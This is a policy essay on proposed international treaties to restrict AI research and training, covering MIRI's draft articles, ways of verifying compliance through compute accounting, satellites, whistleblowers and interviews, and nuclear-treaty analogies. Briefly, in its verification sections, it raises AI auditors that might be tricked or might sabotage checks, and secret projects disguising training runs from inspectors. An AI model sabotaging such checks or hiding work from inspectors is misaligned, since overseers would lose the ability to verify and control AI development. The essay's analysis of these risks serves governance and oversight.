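An optimiser is the rule that decides how far to move each weight at each step of training. If a doctoral student finds one that needs 20% fewer operations, the web version clearly restricts the work, because its *Article II* names optimisers among the methods it covers and any gain in efficiency counts. Under the November text the student can probably continue, since a 20% saving is hardly dramatic. But savings multiply, so if ten students each found an independent improvement of that size, the compute needed would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its earlier level.

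It is unclear how much progress the narrower wording would allow. Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the past gains they could reconstruct to two large advances, and the word "dramatically" would cover both if someone recognised them early enough. But the first danger Scher and colleagues give as a reason to restrict research is the "fast grind" of ordinary progress. In their commentary they write that the prohibition must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which describes the web version better than the article they drafted.

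A theorem in pure mathematics would be outside both versions when it was proved, because no category covers mathematics as such. Suppose that five years later an engineer sees that the theorem leads to a much cheaper way to train models. The engineer's method would be restricted, and the division could extend its categories to further work on the theorem, but it could do nothing about the theorem itself, which would already be in libraries everywhere. Governments would have to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, but the engineer would use it only after recognising the method's importance. Scher calls the later effects of research inherently difficult to predict, as the publication of a step towards plutonium in 1940 showed. Some mathematics is much closer to AI from the start. A proof about how to make gradient descent converge faster might itself amount to a better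 training method, and the division would have to decide whether the mathematician could publish it.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often to make it safer. Suppose a team discovers how a model keeps track of a long argument, and engineers could use the discovery to train models that reason better. Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. The team's explanation might be legal, since explaining a model does not improve it, but the better training method would be restricted under the web version, and under the November text if the gain were significant. The division could sensibly treat such work as controlled and review the team's papers before publication, a measure Scher considers for controlled research. Prohibiting the work would hold back the science needed to end the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers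 have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The result could also depend on how engineers used the discovery. If they steered a finished model while it was running, without changing its weights, neither list would clearly cover the work, even if the model became far more capable. The definitions in both versions exclude such techniques and give prompting as the example. But the commentary on the November text counts better methods for running models as progress that the prohibition needs to cover.

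A faster AI chip is the easiest case, because both versions name it and neither sets a minimum improvement. The division would only have to decide whether the design work was controlled or prohibited. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A better graphics chip for games might count as an AI chip if people could repurpose it. They expect monitoring chip factories to do little harm to other industries, because a finished AI chip is easy to tell from a phone chip. Research is harder to separate. Factories make both kinds of chip with some of the same processes, so an engineer who improves a process for phone chips may improve it for AI chips too.

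### Two treaties that leave research free

Most other proposals avoid these problems by regulating only training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed them and found that they would start regulating models trained with somewhere between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, depending on the proposal.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains one of the simplest draft treaties. Members would ban systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that MIRI later chose. Developers and users of systems above 10²¹ operations would have to follow safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. The ban is stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because it covers possession and use as well as development, so nobody could legally run GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

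Miotti defines "algorithmic improvement" but doesn't restrict it. Members would instead meet at least once a year to review the limits, and expect to lower them as methods improve. The optimiser, the theorem, the interpretability finding and the faster chip would all be legal. But members must also prohibit the development of human-level AI, however much compute it takes, and a strict government could treat research aimed at that goal as development.

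Scholefield and colleagues propose a less restrictive treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, first put it forward in 2024. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would choose a compute threshold. Developers working above it would undergo audits of their models, security and management. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause its development. Otherwise developers could train models of any size by any method, and those working below the threshold would not need an audit. The treaty would place no new limits on researchers or chip designers.

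Countries would give up far less under this treaty than under MIRI's, but its safety depends on the audits. Scholefield and colleagues accept that testing is an immature science and cannot give total confidence in a model. They partly compensate by requiring that the institutes be convinced the risk is acceptable, so officials do not have to prove a danger before acting. Scher and colleagues want to stop development earlier because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would test models at intervals during development, which reduces the risk of a dangerous model being built if dangerous abilities emerge gradually and the tests detect them.

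### Vague boundaries and lost science

Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" leave researchers unsure what is forbidden. In effect, Article VIII appoints a committee to write the actual definition later. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the earlier draft given three months before MIRI published the agreement, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

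Scher and colleagues reply that the categories have to change as the technology does, so somebody must have the power to revise them. They compare the division to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that decides from day to day which information about nuclear weapons is secret. But that agency applies a definition that Congress wrote for a fairly narrow subject, while the division would both write and apply the rules for a field with tens of thousands of researchers. MIRI's later work on verification does not settle which research to restrict either, because Scher deliberately leaves that question aside.

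The exemption for applications is less clear than it looks, because a method can spread far beyond its first use. The transformer's inventors developed it mainly for translation, which looks like a specific application, so the exemption might well have covered their work. A more practical rule might restrict any method that also works well on unrelated subjects, though officials could test for that only once the method existed.

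Even a clear boundary would block some useful science. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", though they accept that the rules may have to be somewhat broad within the field. When MIRI announced the agreement in *New Report*, it wrote more bluntly that the agreement "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities".

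The damage outside AI would probably not be negligible, because scientists in other fields also use general-purpose models. The attack on HAWK came from a general-purpose model, not a specialised program for breaking codes. Cryptographers and biologists could keep today's general models and build better specialised ones, but they would not get the next generation of general models. Scher and colleagues count such losses among the agreement's drawbacks, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. A more precise definition would not make the agreement worthwhile to someone who thinks the chance is far smaller.

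Scher warns that officials might also damage research that the treaty permits, or misuse their powers to suppress legitimate work. Vague rules make both more likely. An inspector who finds a student with eight chips and a new optimiser needs to be able to tell from the rules whether the student has broken the law.

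## Could anyone check that the research had stopped?

A treaty against AI research would require each government to give up work that its rivals might continue in secret, so few would sign unless they could check on one another. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, looks for lessons in the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

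AI has a similar divide. Large data centres are hard to hide, and engineers have a fairly clear idea of how to monitor them. But research can take place on a few chips in an ordinary office, and checking it depends much more on what people disclose.

### Declared data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of data centres into four questions. Did the chips do the work their owner declared? Did that work obey the rules? Did the chips also do any undeclared work? Does anyone have undeclared chips? A cheat only has to get past the weakest check. The proposal covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

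An owner would not want to show its code and model weights to a rival country's inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University, describes a way round this. While the chips run, equipment in the data centre records a cryptographic commitment, a short string that can later be used to check the data but doesn't reveal them. The owner later sends the code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. A program there confirms that the material matches the commitment and tests it against the rules, and the inspectors learn only the result.

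Baker and colleagues count six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

The sensors would support a kind of bookkeeping. Inspectors would estimate from the power use how many operations the chips had performed, subtract the declared work, and ask about the remainder. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40% of their peak speed:

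10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

If the estimate is off by 3%, about 10²⁴ operations could go unaccounted for, as much as the largest training run that MIRI's draft would allow. An experiment of 10²¹ operations, enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study, would be 0.003% of the total. This kind of accounting could reveal a large secret training run, but it could not detect a small experiment.

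Most of the equipment was not ready in 2025. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that governments could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years to design and install. Baker and colleagues thought that, until researchers made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round all the technical layers. Chip security has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Taps on all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign other hardware, and precise bookkeeping might need a sensor on each of several million chips. The neutral data centre would also have to be secure against both governments that built it.

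Researchers have since worked on some of the parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an H200 chip, some taken while training was hidden in work declared as answering users' requests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on exported chips, for example by having auditors direct a live video tour of a data centre or ask a buyer to return a particular chip at short notice.

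But *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers doing such work as a small group. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a 1 December overview whose author disclaims expertise, concludes that the tools are still not ready to deploy. If governments paused training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power, but nobody can then use it to run existing models either, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out.

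Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems achievable for large training runs at known sites, but it is harder for undeclared data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how large a data centre must be for outsiders to detect it. Satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which use about ten megawatts, if the owners don't try to hide them. One automated classifier found every site in its sample above that level and missed every one below it. A site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it.

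Records of chip sales help fill the gap. Public research has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They think tracking new chips would be much easier, because so few factories make them.

MIRI's draft would require owners to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably detect only clusters more than 600 times that size, so enforcing the limit would depend on sales records, informants and owners' honesty.

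### Three kinds of violator

Scher's 2026 paper on checking research starts by considering who might break a ban. A government might run a covert project with excellent security and perhaps a hidden data centre. An established AI company might also break it. These companies have the most expertise, but they are generally law-abiding and their locations are known. A rogue academic or a small group might act out of conviction, but with few resources they would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

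At a known company, inspectors have to find out what the staff are doing, but in the other cases they first have to find out that a project exists. Scher lists 28 measures, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Measures |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detectors; sting operations |
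| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design software; checks on chip factories; signed statements by several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in models; secure workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; review of training data; monitoring of chips for forbidden experiments; chips that run only approved models |
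| Spread of knowledge and tools (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing existing algorithms and data |

Some of these, such as training for researchers, make violations less likely rather than detect them. Scher considers a few measures especially useful: whistleblowers and intelligence gathering against covert projects, automated review of code and of models' answers at declared organisations, and review of large training runs for new methods.

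### Finding a secret project

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state laboratory would pay no penalty, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards. The laboratory's staff would also be risking much more than their careers, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

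The main weakness is that somebody who knows about the project has to be willing to talk, and a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between inspectors and all AI staff, so that attending one does not mark anyone as an informant. That would help at declared companies, but inspectors would not know to meet the staff of a secret laboratory.

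Intelligence agencies can look for such a laboratory without its government's help. They can intercept messages, recruit sources, and follow payments for chips or staff. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. But much AI research needs only a few chips, which are harder to detect than the reactors, missiles and test sites involved in nuclear weapons.

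The few people with the right skills may be easier to track than the equipment. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without attracting attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and realised that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A research ban would remove that clue, since everyone would stop publishing at once, but colleagues would still notice if a well-known scientist stopped answering them.

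Intelligence can also be wrong. Scher cites Britain's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction on the methods agencies have used to find secret programmes. The review came after the invasion of Iraq, which Britain had joined partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist. A false report of a secret AI laboratory could also have serious consequences, and the accused government would have trouble disproving it.

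### Watching known laboratories

At declared organisations, an AI system could read all the code, experiment logs and research notes and report only what looked like a violation. Programmers already use such tools to find bugs. But inspectors would need proof that the system had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it. They would also have to be sure that the AI was competent and was not sabotaging the checks.

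Similar software could screen people's questions to AI models and the models' answers, to stop people from using a permitted model for prohibited research. AI companies already screen for other forbidden uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add prohibited research to the list, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything.

If inspectors miss a small experiment, reviewers could still find the new method when someone uses it in a large training run. Suppose a group develops a better training method on a hidden cluster. To build a powerful model with it, the group would probably need far more chips, and most large clusters are monitored. Their owners would have to submit their training code, and reviewers would check it for undeclared methods. The group would still have made the discovery, but it could not openly use it at scale.

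This measure suits AI better than most of the others do, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past advances saved far more compute in large models than in small ones. It fails if the group also has a large hidden data centre, or if the new method works so well that a small cluster is enough. Scher cites no precedent for it.

Some of the simpler measures could be modeled on rules in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a treaty could similarly place auditors in AI companies. American law makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. An AI company could have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no prohibited research was under way. Signed statements take little effort, but they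 would not protect against a government that had ordered everyone to lie.

The measures that work best at known laboratories are not ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded whistleblowing, espionage and tracking researchers as technically ready. They judged that surveillance of research needed significant work and that automated auditors had no working prototypes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimated that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year. They expected AI systems that check secret data and report only the result to take one to four years.

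An early treaty would therefore rely mostly on people, and experts disagree about whether that is enough. Baker and colleagues treat interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence as complete layers of verification, although they call their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues think such methods are too unreliable to support an agreement alone. The disagreement matters more for research, which often leaves no physical evidence, than for data centres, where technical checks can eventually supplement these methods.

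### Whom Article IX would watch

The number of researchers that inspectors would have to watch depends on which researchers are counted. Scher puts the total in the tens of thousands. Far fewer people build any one model. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. In 2025 David Luan, the head of an Amazon research laboratory, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with enough compute to develop a frontier model.

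In the annotated web version of MIRI's draft, *Article IX* divides the work between national and international authorities. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what is forbidden, and punishes violations in proportion to their severity. The agency would also run the secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries and pass the reports to the treaty's research division.

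The international side could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, and track their jobs and whereabouts. It could also station auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The division would report what it learned to the treaty's executive council, keeping as much as possible confidential. These measures are only examples, and the division could add others. The notes to the article suggest that members consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

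The International Science and Technology Center grew out of an American programme to secure weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they had less reason to sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers would be harder to compensate because companies now pay them so much, but they would probably be less tempted to break the law if they had other interesting work.

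Criminal penalties would stop much of the research before any inspections began. Scher expects most people and companies to obey, investors to withdraw and the research to become stigmatized. On that basis, Scher's speculative estimate is that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, provided people believe the ban will be enforced. If 30,000 people do such research today, the remaining effort would equal that of 300 to 3,000 people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, so even 300 people would be enough for one serious project if a government gathered them in one place and gave them chips. They would achieve much less if they were scattered and in hiding.

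### When AI systems do the research

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, because violators could use them both for experiments and for running AI systems that do the research. A project now needs chips and human experts, but it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force.

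Automation makes whistleblowers less useful because fewer people know about a project. If each of *n* insiders has an independent chance *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, a project with 287 insiders has about a 94% chance of exposure within a year. The chance is 18% with 20 insiders and 5% with five. The 1% is only an illustration, and a government that picks its staff for loyalty could lower it. But the number of insiders affects a project's chance of staying secret more than almost anything else, and AI can let a project use fewer people without slowing it down.

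Some people would probably still know about a secret project because, as Baker and colleagues point out, somebody has to direct it and build and maintain its data centre. They also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone able to run a secret laboratory could probably remove this training, though that would involve even more people.

A model that can do AI research is also much easier to run than to train. Barnett notes that training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to another country, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor small clusters everywhere, not just large ones.

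A treaty could try to prevent such models from being built by capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research skill. Scher concedes that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that a model was harmless. The cap would also have to take effect before such a model existed. If governments wait for clearer evidence of danger, the AI progress that produces this evidence may also leave them unable to verify a ban.

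### Surveillance of scientists

The measures in Article IX would apply to people whom nobody suspects of a crime. A mathematician who once worked on training methods might have to tell an international body about every change of job and attend interviews about private conversations. A government could use the same powers against scientists it disliked for other reasons. Employees on secret government projects already accept monitoring software and restrictions on what they publish, but unlike most AI researchers, they chose jobs with those conditions.

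Scher accepts that governments could misuse the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The main safeguard is to have software do most of the monitoring and involve a human only when it finds something suspicious. A researcher's own country could also oversee interviews, and search warrants could require approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. Some measures, such as whistleblower programmes, intrude so little that Scher sees hardly any risk of misuse.

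These safeguards would make abuse harder in countries with independent courts. They would do little for a researcher whose own government is abusing the powers, especially if that government also supervises the interviews. Automated review makes it easy to watch everyone all the time, and it protects privacy only if the software discards what it reads.

Experts disagree about lie detectors. Scher suggests funding research to improve them and using them on researchers and officials, and argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because better lie detectors would be too easy to abuse. Screening everyone could also flag far more innocent people than violators. Suppose 30 out of 30,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It would flag 24 violators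 and about 1,500 innocent researchers, and all of them would be investigated.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material much as Baker and colleagues want to do for compute. Its inspectors compare a country's declarations with their own measurements, install cameras that show signs of tampering, and check the designs of new plants for hidden rooms. Enriching uranium also leaves tiny particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab years later. AI inspectors would lack this advantage, because an experiment on a computer may leave nothing behind once its owner has erased the files.

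Even with that advantage, the agency has missed secret work. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq worked towards a bomb in buildings they did not inspect. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. The IAEA also reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. Scher thinks a treaty body could easily do the same with AI papers, which would catch people who broke the ban openly.

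The START treaties on nuclear missiles show that rivals can accept intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, as Barnett argues. But those inspectors counted weapons at agreed sites. A research treaty would require governments to show that they had no secret AI programme anywhere, including in their military data centres. A government with no such programme may still refuse inspections because it keeps other secrets in those data centres.

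The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closer to the problem of research, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Members declare relevant activities, keep records, and let inspectors interview staff. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other country has no right to refuse. No country has used this power. A government that demands such an inspection is publicly accusing another of cheating, and it needs to know which building to name. Intelligence agencies might identify a chemical plant from its equipment and deliveries, but an office with eight chips looks like any other office.

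Biology resembles AI research even more closely, because a small laboratory with ordinary equipment can do dangerous work. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors, and its members spent years negotiating inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheaters.

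## What would a treaty offer and ask of states without advanced AI?

Most countries have no company that could train a frontier model, but a ban on AI research would still need their cooperation, because a developer who wanted to continue could move to any country outside the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A treaty would therefore require states without advanced AI to admit inspectors and stay behind the frontier, and it would have to offer them something in return. Many proposals for such a deal borrow from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

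### The nuclear bargain

The NPT has two classes of member. The official text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Most of the treaty's main articles have a rough counterpart for AI.

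| NPT article | What it requires or allows | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Nuclear states do not pass on weapons or help others make them; the others do not make or accept them | AI states guard their model weights and methods; the others do not train frontier models |
| III | Non-nuclear states accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities; members sell them nuclear material only under inspection | Inspectors check data centres; members sell chips only to countries that admit inspectors |
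| IV | All members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear research and use, and those that can must help the others | Access to chips, models and harmless research |
| VI | All members negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | AI states limit their own development |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests | A member could leave with the chips and models it had received |

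Article VIII lets any of the five nuclear states block an amendment, so the other members cannot vote themselves a better deal.

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has 191 parties if North Korea still counts. North Korea joined in 1985, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). It left in 2003 on one day's notice instead of the required three months, arguing that it had served the rest of the notice period ten years earlier. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, they would first have to give up their nuclear weapons, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

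Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls that record impressive by historical standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason. Bomb material is hard to make, and countries such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of building their own weapons.

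The nuclear states have done much worse on their own promise to disarm. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and China is building up its arsenal faster. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York that spring, the five nuclear states forced the removal of a call for them to begin disarmament talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told them they were wrong to assume that other countries would keep their side of the treaty regardless, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

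The conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a dispute over Iran. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. The inspection agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. Still, any government deciding whether to admit AI inspectors will notice that Iran's sites were bombed even though it had admitted nuclear inspectors.

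The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its members could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. They chose to extend it indefinitely in 1995, and the non-nuclear states thereby gave up their best means of pressure on the nuclear states. States without advanced AI could avoid that mistake by insisting on an AI treaty that lapses unless they renew it. But an end date would encourage everyone to prepare for the race that might follow.

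### Who would count as an AI state?

Nothing in AI separates states with advanced AI from those without it as clearly as a nuclear test marks a nuclear state. A test happens on a particular day, and other countries can usually detect it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and colleagues, 2026) covers places that are neither superpowers nor bystanders, and a treaty with two classes would have to put each of them in one or the other.

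Negotiators could define an AI state as one where a company had trained a model using more than a certain number of operations by a certain date. The United States and China would qualify at any plausible threshold, and France might qualify at a low one because of Mistral. But this definition would soon stop distinguishing states with advanced AI from those without it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer will need about 59,000 times less of it after ten years (3¹⁰), and even at 1.3-fold a year, about 14 times less. A university might then be able to reproduce the model that had qualified a country as an AI state, whereas a nuclear bomb from 1967 is still a formidable weapon.

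Counting chips would show what a country can do now, but negotiators would have to decide which country each chip counts towards. An American company may own the chips in a Gulf data centre while the host government controls the land and the electricity. Assigning companies to countries is no easier. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and a smaller laboratory could move to another country.

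Whichever test they chose, negotiators would need a cutoff date that had already passed. The NPT's cutoff passed 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. If governments instead promised special rights to every country with a frontier model by the end of next year, they would start the race they wanted to prevent.

### What would count as peaceful use?

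Article IV gave non-nuclear states their most tangible benefit, which would also be the hardest to copy in an AI treaty. Many members read it as a right to enrich uranium for reactor fuel under inspection, though the same centrifuges can enrich it further for use in a bomb. AI chips pose a similar problem, because a health ministry running a large model on its own premises needs much the same hardware as a developer training one. If the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 were as powerful as H100s, a country running the model domestically would have to declare them under MIRI's draft treaty.

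Research is harder than hardware to divide into permitted and banned kinds. A physicist can improve a power reactor without designing a weapon, but an AI method developed for one application, as the transformer was, can spread to all the others. A general right to AI research would therefore undo a research ban. The treaty could promise finished models, chips for running them and help with specialised applications, which is less than Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises. Kenya, for example, would want something in exchange for its computer scientists giving up work that Californians had done freely for decades.

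### Keeping the lead or stopping together

An AI treaty could let the AI states keep their lead and ask other states not to develop advanced AI. The AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), moved in this direction without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also lets the leading powers continue, though it expects them to deter one another from seeking dominance. Its nonproliferation plan is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and have developers build in safeguards, so that these groups could not use AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

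Almost every government fears terrorists, so many would cooperate with that plan for little reward. But the plan gives them much less reason to abstain from frontier AI themselves. A country that abstained would be relying on the restraint of states that had promised it nothing, and the history of Article VI suggests that even a promise may do little to restrain them.

MIRI's draft agreement treats AI states and non-AI states alike, at least in its limits on training and research, which would apply to a laboratory in California on the same day as to one in Kenya. The AI states would therefore begin by accepting the kind of restraint that the nuclear states only agreed to negotiate. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks.

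The equality would be incomplete, because everyone could keep the models they already had, and American and Chinese companies own most of the best ones. Countries without their own could download open weights, but they would have to pay for closed models or do without. The United States and China would also govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect their council to admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Most members of the United Nations would not qualify, though the Netherlands might, because the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips.

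Members would get access to chips in return. Article I of the draft allows only members to own AI chips or factories that could contribute to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The notes to the earlier web version, on the If Anyone Builds It site, describe an incentive to join: members could make and own such chips without provoking a response from other states. A member could normally expect approval to buy chips, but not the equipment for making them, because chips go out of date within a few years, while a country that joined, built chip factories and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many years. That precaution makes sense after North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would also keep most members from ever making their own chips.

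### Access in exchange for inspection

Other proposals let countries develop frontier AI under supervision, and use trade to persuade them to accept it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that followed the safety rules of a new international agency. A small group of producers could run the scheme. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each sensitive item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

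Belfield expects the incentive to last because chips age too quickly to stockpile. A country that broke the rules would lose future deliveries and could win them back by complying. No country would be permanently excluded for what it had or had not built by a certain date, as India is under the NPT. Belfield grants that critics might still see an unfair divide, and that large buyers with little regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent the conditions. The scheme also leaves algorithm research unrestricted, and countries short of chips would have a strong reason to pursue it.

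*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they enforced minimum safety standards. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries chips. Eventually, a country might have to adopt these trade rules to keep its own certificate. Penalties would then apply unless governments agreed to waive them, whereas governments normally have to agree before they can punish a rule-breaker.

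Each country's own regulator would inspect its companies, so AI states would not have to show their laboratories to foreigners. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it, and one with no frontier developers would have little to monitor. The import ban would be much harder to apply, because engineers, designers and accountants now use AI widely in their work, and a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design an imported shoe.

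Trager and colleagues want states without frontier AI to have seats on the board. One of their models, the Financial Action Task Force, sets rules against money laundering. It has about 40 members, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of countries on its blacklist. Without those seats, an AI body could easily end up the same way, with a few countries writing rules that the rest are under pressure to follow.

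*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines safety rules and chip export controls with a duty to share the benefits of AI. The countries that gained most from AI would have to pay for programmes to help the others, especially poorer members. A recipient might choose cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training for its own experts, or cash. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help design the deal from the start, because many developing countries think that earlier schemes, including nuclear ones, delivered less than they promised.

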